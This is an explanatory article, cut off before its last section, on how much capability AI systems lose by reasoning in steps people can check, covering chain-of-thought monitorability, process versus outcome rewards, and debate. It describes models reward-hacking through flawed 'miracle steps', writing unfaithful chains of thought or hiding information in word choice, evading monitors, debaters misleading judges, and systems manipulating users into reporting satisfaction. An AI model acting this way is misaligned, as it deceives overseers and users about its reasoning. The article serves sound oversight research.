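# What it costs AI systems in capability to reason in steps that people can check

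## What checkable reasoning means and how its cost is measured

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is checkable if a person, or a weaker model, can follow it and find the mistakes in it. Many people who work on AI safety want advanced systems to reason this way because it gives people something to inspect besides the result. The worry is that some problems may be solvable only by methods that nobody can follow, so a developer who insists on followable methods could end up with less capable systems than one who doesn't.

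### Tokens, written reasoning and rewards

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. The chain of thought (CoT) is the text in which a model works through a problem before giving its answer.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's written chain of thought (CoT) as working memory. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks in which information moves upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Shorter computations don't have to, and a model's no-CoT capability is what it can solve without writing any reasoning.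 Some newer designs reduce the need to write steps down by using latent reasoning, which takes place in the model's internal numbers rather than in text. A looped transformer, for example, passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes a token.

Developers first train a model to predict human-written text and then improve it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward depends on the quality of the individual steps. Process supervision means training or selecting a system by judging its steps.

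Here is an invented problem. A farm packs 12 trays of 8 eggs, and 17 eggs break. How many are left? A model writes:

1. The total is 12 times 8.
2. 12 × 8 = 86.
3. 86 − 17 = 79.

The answer, 79, is correct, but the model gave 12 × 8 as 86 instead of 96, then 86 − 17 as 79 instead of 69, so the two errors canceled. An outcome reward gives this attempt full credit, while a process reward that scores the share of correct steps gives it a third. Training on the outcome reward makes this kind of working more likely, although with other numbers the two errors would usually not cancel.

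Real models do reach right answers through faulty reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) show a model working out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. It wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted such cases into six types. One is numerical coincidence, as when a model cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. Another is the "miracle step", where the correct expression appears after confused reasoning that doesn't support it. Memorization is a likely source of miracle steps. When the researchers made a small model answer without showing any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the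 miracle-step problems, compared with 63% for the other types.

Larger models also sometimes reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. On 32 questions that the small model had only ever got right this way, OpenAI's o4-mini got 25 right, 12 of them through flawed reasoning, and GPT-5 got 29 right, 4 of them through flawed reasoning. These 2025 models were tested on questions chosen to provoke the fault, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary use. Mang and colleagues treat the pattern as reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what its designers wanted it to measure.

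People can't grade every step of millions of attempts, so researchers train a second model to do the grading. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. An outcome reward model predicts whether a whole solution reaches the right answer. To get training labels for their process reward model, Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first step with a major mistake, then treated all earlier steps as correct and the rest as incorrect. Researchers can use either kind of model to supply rewards during training. They can also use it after training for best-of-n, which means sampling n solutions and keeping the one the scoring model ranks highest.

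### Legible, faithful and monitorable

Reasoning is legible if a person or a weaker model can follow it and spot its errors. The egg solution is legible because any reader can find both errors. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is monitorable if an observer can tell from it what the system is doing.

Text can easily be legible but unfaithful. Suppose a multiple-choice question includes a remark that an expert favors B, and the remark leads the model to choose B. If the chain of thought gives only chemical reasons for B, every sentence may be clear, but the real cause of the answer is missing.

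In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Du, Hoyle and colleagues restarted a model many times from successive points in its own reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps suggested a possible error in almost the same words. One changed nothing, while the other uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Models given only the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of what the data would have allowed.

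*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways text can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with producing tokens, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. No single test catches all three. Researchers plant a cue and check whether the text mentions its influence, alter the text and check whether performance drops, or reword the text and check whether the exact wording carried hidden information.

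A monitor can fail even when it has all the information it needs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a jury of three language models some computer code, another model's security analysis of it, and the reference answer. The jury exactly matched the human labels 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always giving the most common label. In one case it unanimously accepted an explanation of a memory bug that two human reviewers rejected as technically wrong. Whether reasoning is monitorable therefore depends on the monitor, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a property of the monitor and the monitored system together.

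### A score for legibility and coverage

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation directly. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues proposed an easier substitute in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). A second language model reads the chain of thought and scores it from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether the user could follow the text unaided) and on coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same output).

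| What the model wrote before answering | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |
| The full argument in German, to an English question | 0 | 4 |
| Only that it must take the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| All the arithmetic, with no mention of Pythagoras | 4 | 3 |
| The full argument, then a mistaken "correction" to 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

A high legibility score doesn't mean the reasoning is faithful. The text in the last row gets full marks even though it ends with a rejection of the answer the model then gives. The score doesn't depend on correctness either, so the egg solution would get a 4.

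Emmons and colleagues score only hard problems that the model solved, because they assume the model must have needed its written reasoning to solve them. Five models from 2025 averaged 97% to 100% of the maximum score for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage. These models had no particular reason to hide anything, and the researchers say that separate tests must cover deliberate evasion. Written reasoning that a model needs can also fail to show what the model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports such failures on harmless behaviors.

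The score does reflect the effects of training. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training a model for correct answers alone lowered its legibility by 2.1 points out of 100, while training it for faithfulness raised legibility by 1.5. Legibility is harder to compare across companies. Google DeepMind reports it on this scale, but Davies and Bearman found that developers still define the term differently.

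### Three requirements with different costs

"Checkable reasoning" can refer to the final solution, the working, or the training. People often fail to distinguish these, and cite a result about one as if it settled the question for the others.

A checkable final solution is one that a reader or a program can verify line by line, such as a proof. The working that leads to it can take any form. A model could work in ways nobody else can follow and then write a clean solution, as a mathematician might fill notebooks with private scribbles before publishing a proof. But the model must still spend effort writing for the checker, and it may give up correct solutions that are too hard to check. Researchers who trained models to convince a weaker checker have measured this kind of accuracy loss, which is called the legibility tax.

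Readable working requires a model to write out the steps before its answer in a form people can follow. This rules out private shorthand and purely latent reasoning, even though they might be more efficient, and the model may have to write more than it needs to reach the answer. The capability or compute that a developer gives up to keep the chain of thought informative is called the monitorability tax.

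The first difficulty in rewarding individual steps during training is finding graders who can judge them. Uesato and colleagues give the example of laying out a computer chip. Anyone who can measure power use and area can supply an outcome reward, but a grader has to know how to design chips to judge each design decision. Steps can't be rewarded this way if nobody understands which ones are good.

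Step rewards don't guarantee readable or faithful reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding the chain of thought directly can make it a less faithful guide to how the model decides. Models trained on outcomes alone have tended to keep reasoning in ordinary language, apparently because they learned from human text first. So an experiment in which step rewards raise accuracy doesn't show that models can reason readably without losing capability.

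### Two units of cost, and the choice of baseline

An alignment tax is any extra cost of making an AI system behave as people intend, including lost performance, development effort and delay. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike (2022) describes two ways to measure the performance tax. One is the score lost on a task relative to an unaligned baseline, and the other is the extra computing needed at run time to recover that score. If the safer model must always produce two solutions and keep the better one to match the baseline, it uses twice the computing, so the tax is 100%.

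The numbers below are invented. Three versions of a model each try 100 problems, and every attempt uses the same amount of computing. When a version makes three attempts at a problem, a scoring model picks the best one, using negligible computing.

| Version (invented figures) | Correct, one attempt | Correct, best of three | Correct with sound steps, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70 | 76 | 58 |
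| A: trained for right answers only | 80 | 85 | 65 |
| B: trained for right answers and checkable steps | 74 | 80 | 72 |

With one attempt each, A and B use equal compute, and B is 6 points less accurate. B needs three attempts to reach the 80% accuracy that A reaches in one, which takes 200% more compute. To work out either figure from the other, we would need to know how fast B improves with more attempts. If B leveled off at 79%, the accuracy loss at equal compute could still be small, but no amount of extra compute would bring B to 80%.

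The tax depends on the baseline. B scores 4 points higher than the starting model, which makes its tax negative, but 6 points lower than A. A is the relevant baseline for measuring the tax on checkability because it is what a competitor would sell. The choice of score matters as much, since B beats A by 7 points if only correct answers with sound steps count.

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a model tuned to follow instructions, scores fell on some question-answering and translation benchmarks. But tuning made the model so much better at doing what users wanted that human raters on average preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion, as Leike recounts.

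OpenAI faced the same choice when it compared a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can reach about the same capability and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing. If a developer instead used that extra computing to let the large model reason longer, the smaller model would be slightly less capable by comparison.

### Where the question comes from

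*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, March 2020) distinguished how well a system performs against its rivals from what it costs and when it arrives. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, May 2020) made performance competitiveness one of four tests for any safety plan. To meet this test, a safely built system must be able to do the work people would otherwise want from an advanced AI. A separate test, training competitiveness, is whether a leading team could use the training method without losing its lead. Hubinger notes that doing nothing is perfectly safe but doesn't help, because the dangerous systems would still arrive.

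One of the eleven proposals depends directly on checkable steps. It repeatedly trains a model to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help. The result approaches a huge tree of people, each handling a small piece of the problem. Hubinger argues that this would be competitive if people can always break a hard task into easier ones. It would fail if some tasks need sudden insights that no such tree can reproduce.

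The acceptable tax depends on how the AI system is used. Leike suggests that even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market. The limit could be far higher for systems that do safety research. If that research would otherwise cost 1% of the budget for a new model, a 1,000% tax would raise its cost to only 11% of that budget.

Four kinds of evidence bear on how much capability AI systems lose by reasoning in steps that people can check. Mathematical results show what a network can compute with and without written steps. Controlled experiments reward, restrict or remove those steps. Developers publish some measurements of their most capable systems. The fourth kind is arguments about whether competition would push out checkable systems even if they were only slightly less capable.

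## What theory predicts about the cost of checkable steps

If a developer accepts only solutions that people can check, the highest accuracy theoretically possible either stays the same or falls. This is true of any restriction, because the maximum over part of a set is never higher than the maximum over the whole set.

But training finds a solution it can reach from the starting model with the available data and computing, not the best possible one. A restriction or an extra reward can make a good solution easier to reach, so an experiment in which training for checkable steps produces the more capable model is consistent with the mathematics.

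### How step rewards speed up learning

In a hypothetical task with ten steps, a model picks one of two options at each step, and the final answer is right only if all ten picks are right. With an outcome reward, a model that guesses learns nothing until its first success, which takes 1,024 attempts on average. With a process reward, one attempt is enough to learn all ten right picks, because the grade on each step shows which of the two options was right.

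If the model already gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 35% of its attempts, so outcome rewards arrive often. But a failed attempt contains about 1.5 wrong steps and 8.5 right ones on average, and the outcome reward discourages all ten equally. Working out which steps caused the failure is called credit assignment. Training on outcomes can still do this by averaging over many attempts, since right steps appear more often in successes. Step rewards should therefore help most on long problems that the model rarely solves.

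### Which step rewards leave the best policy unchanged

A policy is a rule for choosing the next action in each state. For a model solving a problem, the state is the problem plus the work so far, and the action is the next step. Reward shaping adds rewards along the way to guide learning, but it can change which policy is best.

The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the example of a bicycle that can move forward or back along four positions. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal from the last position earns 100. A designer who wants faster learning adds 3 points for every forward move. A forward move now earns 2 points and a backward move still loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back and does best by never finishing. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated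 bicycle for driving toward a goal and didn't penalize it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. On the bicycle's route, let the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, let the goal have 9, and set γ to 1. Shaping then adds 3 points for each move forward between positions and subtracts 3 for each move back, so going forward and back still loses 2 points, as it did before shaping. Shaping adds 9 points to every route from the first position to the goal, however much it wanders, so the ranking of routes stays the same. More generally, shaping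 lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any other added reward can make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

For written reasoning, a natural potential is the model's chance of reaching the right answer from its current step. A step that raises this chance from 40% to 70% earns 0.3, and a step that lowers it back to 40% loses 0.3. Giving 1 point for every true step and 10 for a right answer doesn't fit the formula, and it would reward a list of 20 true but useless statements with 20 points and a correct four-step solution with only 14.

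Developers often estimate step rewards automatically, by letting a model finish the problem many times from each point and counting successes. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that the result depends on how these estimates are turned into rewards. If each step is rewarded with its advantage, meaning how much better the expected result is after this step than after the model's usual choice, the best policy is preserved. This amounts to shaping with the expected result as the potential. Rewarding each step with the expected result itself, called its Q-value, can favor a worse policy. Suppose one three-step route has Q-values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and another has 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0. The first route has the higher total, 1.8 against 1.6, but it succeeds only 60% of the time, while the second always succeeds. In the worst case that Jia and colleagues constructed,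 the policy trained on Q-values falls short of the best by at least a third of the maximum score.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts from better estimates. Because this kind of shaping changes only where learning starts, it doesn't reduce final capability, but it can't make a model readable either. If the best policy reasons in ways nobody can follow, it is still the best policy after shaping. In that case, a bonus for legibility has to change which policy is best, which can reduce capability.

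### How much data outcome rewards need

The head start would matter little if outcome rewards could teach the same thing from a similar amount of data. Jia and colleagues proved that under certain conditions they can. They consider a fixed set of n recorded attempts, each with H steps and only a total score. They fit a model that assigns a reward to each step so that the rewards add up to the recorded totals, then pass these fitted rewards to any algorithm that needs step rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting error in estimating how well a policy performs is at most a constant times

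H^1.5 × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and C measures how well the recorded attempts cover the policy's behavior. Outcome supervision is then statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors that are polynomial in H.

The important term is C. If the recorded attempts in the ten-step task come from guessing, C is 2, because the best policy takes the right option at each step twice as often as a guesser does. If the data had to cover whole attempts, the figure would be 1,024 and would double with every extra step. Under the theorem, outcome supervision depends on the smaller figure, whereas it was usually thought to depend on the larger one.

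Errors in the fitted rewards can cancel within a single attempt. The rewards could be 3 points too high in the first half and 3 too low in the second, and the total would still be right. But if many attempts pass through the same intermediate state, the second half of one could equally have followed the first half of another, and errors that cancel in one combination show up in the totals of others.

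This argument applies only when different attempts share states, which a language model's attempts hardly ever do, because the state of a model writing token by token is the whole text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then essentially becomes the whole-attempt figure, in their discussion of a training method based on preferences between answers. Guarantees of this type become very weak for both kinds of supervision, so a developer can't learn much about which kind to use from the fact that the guarantees are equivalent.

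Polynomial factors can also be large. Ren and Xie (2026) found in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that, in a task of H steps, the number of attempts needed grows as H⁴ with outcome labels, compared with H³ in the known lower bound for step labels. For a task of 100 steps, that extra factor is 100. But each attempt with step labels needs H of them, so the total number of labels grows at about the same rate either way, and the saving disappears if a step label costs as much as an outcome label.

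A more serious limit is the assumption that the total score is a sum of step scores, because a calculation is usually right only if every step is right. For such all-or-nothing scores, Ren and Xie proved that a learner with a fixed set of outcome-labeled attempts may need on the order of 2^H of them, even when C is at most 2. By their bound, getting within an eighth of the best success rate takes at least 256 attempts for 10 steps and about 280 trillion for 50. Assigning all the credit to the last step would turn the score into a sum, but the state would then have to record whether any earlier step had failed. Guessing rarely reaches the last step without a failure, so C would become very large.

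Language models avoid the worst of this because they start out better than guessing. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 50 steps correctly about once in 200 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. It also makes new attempts as it learns. For that setting, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs only about H times as many attempts as a comparable method with step rewards, again under a coverage condition. But outcome rewards can fail badly even on short tasks. The paper describes two-step problems whose rewards depend on d hidden numbers, where the number of attempts needed is proportional to d² with step rewards but exponential in d with outcome rewards.

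Training a model only on whether final answers are right can sometimes teach it to judge steps too. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes a checker that writes out its reasoning about a solution, then predicts whether the answer is right. If its predictions are accurate, its reasoning must contain information about which steps are correct, provided that the checker can't predict the outcome from superficial features and that right answers depend closely on right steps. The second condition fails when solutions reach the right answer through miracle steps.

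All these theorems assume accurate step rewards, so they don't cover a grader who marks down a correct step because it is hard to follow.

### Written steps add computing power

A transformer gains capability by writing out steps instead of answering at once, because its fixed number of layers limits how many consecutive operations it can do per token.

Suppose someone swaps five cups around n times and asks where each cup ended up. The simple method updates the arrangement after every swap, which takes n steps in a row. A parallel method can combine the swaps in pairs, then pair the results, and so on, but the number of rounds still grows with n. Researchers widely conjecture that no method with a fixed number of rounds works for every n. A model that writes down the arrangement after each swap only has to make one easy update at a time.

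In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on the number of steps it writes.

| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve |
| About log n | At most slightly more, with no known practical example |
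| About n | Any task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one pass, such as tracking the cups |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The results in the lower two rows assume a small change to the standard architecture. The claim that they show more computational power than the first row also relies on conjectures about complexity classes. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey from August 2026, still describes the larger classes as "believed" to be more powerful.

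Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result for networks that store each number with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do. With T written steps, such a network can compute anything that a circuit with T logic gates can. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Modular addition, which is easy to do in parallel, needed only one layer in its simplest form. The other three were composing permutations (the cup problem), repeatedly squaring a number, and evaluating a logic circuit. A few layers were enough for these three tasks when the transformers wrote out steps, but without written steps they needed many layers or failed.

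None of this requires the steps to be readable. In the proofs, the tokens record the state of a simulated machine, and any private code would work as well. The extra power doesn't have to come from text either. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), earlier work had shown that a looped transformer can do every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can with the same number of iterations. When the number of iterations grows only as log n, the looped transformer can do strictly more. The advantage comes from longer serial computation, which a developer can get by raising a model's opaque serial depth, the amount of consecutive computation it can do without writing anything readable.

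### How much a token can carry

Latent reasoning also seems to have much higher bandwidth than reasoning in tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000). An internal state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each nominally holds 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as many. If a model has to write each step of reasoning as a single token, it would seem to lose nearly everything it has worked out.

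The usable gap is much smaller because a transformer doesn't discard its earlier internal states when it writes a token. In the standard design, as Merrill and Sabharwal describe it, each new step can attend to all the previous ones. The token is a bottleneck only for results from late layers that early layers need to use again.

The figure of 65,536 bits is also a measure of storage, and some of those bits rarely affect the output. Two states that differ only in the last bit of one number will nearly always lead to the same next token. Many intermediate results are also small. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so an arrangement takes less than 7 bits to record and could fit in one token. A model can spread a larger result over many tokens, but this takes longer. Copying out the full nominal state would take about 4,000 tokens.

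The 17 bits are also a maximum, and readable text carries far less because ordinary prose is full of predictable words, which convey little information. By the bandwidth argument, reasoning in readable text should therefore noticeably reduce a system's capability when the intermediate result is large and hard to put into words, such as a rough ranking of thousands of candidate moves. It should have little effect on arithmetic or step-by-step deduction.

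### When checking is easier than finding

Recovering two large primes from their product is far harder than multiplying them. Once a model has found the factors, anyone can multiply them to check the result, so requiring a checkable final solution takes away almost none of the model's capability on this problem, even if people can't follow its working.

Many useful conclusions have no such short proof. One proposal for these cases is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges. The judge doesn't have to read the whole argument, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested this with human debaters on physics questions and found a problem they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater can often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which both sides know is wrong although neither knows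 where the mistake is.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. The honest debater shows that it has prime factors by running a reliable test that doesn't reveal them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which, because reliably knowing would require being able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, since the two arguments look so different. But in the physics debates, they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying, and these looked much like honest ones.

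A debater can build an argument by choosing a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, arguing that the sub-claim implies the answer, and repeating the process. After enough rounds, a debater defending a wrong answer has made several false claims without knowing which ones are false.

Spot checks work poorly when a single error can make a long argument wrong. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one fatal error, a judge who checks 50 steps at random finds the error 5% of the time. If a wrong argument would contain 100 errors, the same 50 checks would find at least one more than 99% of the time. People can therefore trust an argument if it is short enough to check in full, or if it could be wrong only by containing many errors. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of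 argument.

Whether people can check an argument matters for capability as well as for safety. An expert may be rightly confident because of concepts and instincts built up over many cases, yet have no argument of reasonable length that a layperson could check line by line. If a developer accepts only checkable arguments, an AI system can't use that kind of knowledge. Even where a checkable version exists, it may be far too long. For example, if putting a 1,000-step computation in a form people could follow cubed the number of steps, the result would have a billion steps.

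The main reply from debate theory is a 2025 protocol called prover-estimator debate. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in earlier protocols a dishonest strategy that takes little computing can leave the honest side with a problem that takes a great deal. In the new protocol, one system breaks a claim into parts, and the other only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, without finding the hidden flaw. The honest side can then win with about as much computing as its opponent if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion.

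That condition doesn't eliminate the loss of capability. The protocol makes it harder to win with a false claim, but a system may still be unable to establish a true claim whose only known arguments are unstable. The size of the loss would depend on how many useful truths have stable arguments, which the theorem doesn't determine.

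## Experiments that pick solutions by scoring their steps

The claim that checkable reasoning does not reduce capability, or even increases it, is based largely on two experiments in mathematics. In both, a model attempted each problem many times and the researchers then picked one attempt. Both compared labels on individual steps with labels on final answers. Later experiments have narrowed the claim considerably.

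### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with worked solutions, to train the same 70-billion-parameter model in two ways. Under process supervision, the model learned to imitate the worked solutions. Under outcome supervision, it was given five worked examples, attempted the training problems and then trained on its attempts that reached the right answer, over several rounds. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose one by majority vote, which selects the most common answer, or with a reward model. Annotators then checked 200 solutions with right answers from each system for mistakes in the working.

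| Model learned from | Solution picked by | Wrong answers | Flawed working among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training gave nearly the same share of wrong answers, but the model trained on answers alone had flawed working far more often. The share of answers that were right and had sound working was about 61% in the first row and about 69% in the second. The rates in the last column are rough because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if two annotators both had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if one was enough, so the small gap between the two reward models means little.

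The paper's abstract reports a larger fall in flawed working, from 14.0% to 3.4%, but these figures don't compare process with outcome supervision. The 14.0% comes from an earlier 540-billion-parameter model that had only seen examples in its prompt, and the 3.4% from a system that learned from worked solutions and then from an outcome reward model. Replacing the outcome reward model with a process reward model gave about the same result, 3.8%.

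Outcome labels did so well partly because the outcome reward model had learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the measured outcome, as when a system manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

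On these problems, process supervision barely reduced accuracy. It did require more labeling, since a worked solution is hundreds of tokens long and a final answer is only one to four.

### The 78% result

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, May 2023) reported a clear advantage for step labels. The OpenAI researchers used MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K, and collected far more labels. People judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a model built from GPT-4, and OpenAI released the labels as the PRM800K dataset. Labelers marked each step positive, neutral or negative, usually stopping at the first negative one. Because labeling was expensive, the researchers mainly showed labelers solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current process reward model.

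The finished process reward model gives each step a probability of being correct. Multiplying these probabilities gives the solution's score, which is the estimated chance that every step is right. Here is how that works on the egg problem from earlier (12 trays of 8 eggs, 17 of which break), with three attempts and invented scores:

| Working | Answer | Step scores | Product | Outcome model's score |
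|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 17 = 79 | 79 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 17 = 89 | 89 | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| 12 × 8 = 106; 106 − 17 = 89 | 89 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.55 |

Majority voting picks 89 because two different mistakes happen to give that answer. The outcome model scores the second attempt highest, but that attempt is also wrong. Choosing by step scores selects the first attempt, which is the only correct one.

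Multiplying step scores puts long solutions at a disadvantage. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, less than the 0.64 from two steps at 0.8 each. Using the lowest step score as the solution's score avoids this, but Lightman and colleagues found it made little difference (77.6% of problems solved, against 78.2% with multiplying).

Lightman and colleagues tested on 500 problems, with 1,860 attempts at each. They report that the process reward model picked a right answer for 78.2% of the problems, the outcome reward model for 72.4% and majority voting for 69.6%. The process model's lead grew with the number of attempts. With more attempts, a scorer has more correct solutions to choose from, but also more convincing wrong ones. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome model did slightly worse as the number of attempts grew, while the process model did not.

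OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced these results, described process supervision as having "a negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain". This means that the method OpenAI considered safer also performed better, in this case by 5.8 points of accuracy, which would give developers a commercial reason to adopt it. OpenAI considered it safer because it rewards reasoning that people have endorsed. OpenAI added that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

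### What the 78% result leaves open

Lightman and colleagues used the step labels to train only the model that picked solutions, and deliberately left further training of the model that wrote them for later work. Both reward models therefore scored the same solutions, so readability didn't differ between the two conditions. The experiment shows that step labels can produce a model that picks solutions better, but not whether a model that writes solutions loses capability when it is trained toward steps that people approve of. Any loss of capability from checkable reasoning would most likely appear during that training. A 2023 LessWrong post, also titled *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, made a similar objection that the experiments were about capability and were connected to safety only by analogy.

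The comparison was also uneven. The outcome model learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem. Its training set was about ten times as large as the process model's, and the two didn't overlap. The process model learned from PRM800K, whose solutions were chosen because they were hard to judge, and only about 14% of them reached the right answer. Giving both models the same data wouldn't have been fair either, since an outcome model trained mostly on failures would do badly. Outcome labels are also nearly free because a program can check the final answers in MATH, whereas the step labels took a large team of people.

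To separate these effects, the researchers ran a smaller experiment with models whose initial training used about 200 times less computing. They took sets of 1 to 200 solutions per problem and labeled each set in three ways. They used the large process reward model in place of human labelers.

- For process labels, it marked the steps up to the first mistake.
- For strict outcome labels, it marked a solution right only if it judged every step right.
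- For ordinary outcome labels, a program checked the final answer.

Process labels produced the best picker at every training set size, so mismatched data can't fully explain the original result. Strict outcome labels came second, clearly ahead of ordinary ones. Part of the advantage of process supervision on MATH therefore comes from catching solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The rest comes from knowing where the first mistake is, which makes credit assignment easier.

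This experiment also suggests why Uesato and colleagues had found almost no difference. They had fewer than 10,000 step labels, and in the smaller experiment a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. Process supervision did better as the number of step labels grew. Selecting which solutions to label also helped, making each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

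The process model also did better than the alternatives in subjects close to mathematics. On 234 questions from recent calculus, physics, chemistry and mathematics exams, it picked right answers for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for voting. Solutions in all of these subjects divide naturally into steps that are either right or wrong.

### Step labels without people

Hand-labeling another dataset like PRM800K would be too expensive for most developers. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labelers with the automatic method described earlier, which counts how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from a given step. It used eight continuations per step. If three succeed, the step gets a "soft" label of 3/8 or a "hard" label of 1, since a hard label of 1 requires only one success. Wang and colleagues trained their scorer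 on hard labels.

Wang and colleagues used this scorer to pick from 256 solutions to each MATH problem. It beat an outcome reward model for all three solvers they tried, by 1.7 to 4.1 points. On the easier GSM8K problems, it won by 0.7 to 1.4 points. They also used the scores as a training reward, with gains of a similar size.

These labels still grade each step, but they lose much of the safety rationale for process supervision because nobody reads the steps. A step gets a good label if continuations from it succeed, even if no person could follow it, so a high score no longer means that people would endorse the reasoning.

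The labels can also be wrong about whether a step is correct. Suppose a solution to the egg problem begins with 12 × 8 = 86. If one of eight continuations corrects the error, or makes a second error that cancels it, the first step gets a hard label of "correct". On a difficult problem, a correct step gets labeled "incorrect" if all eight continuations fail later.

### Testing the step scorers

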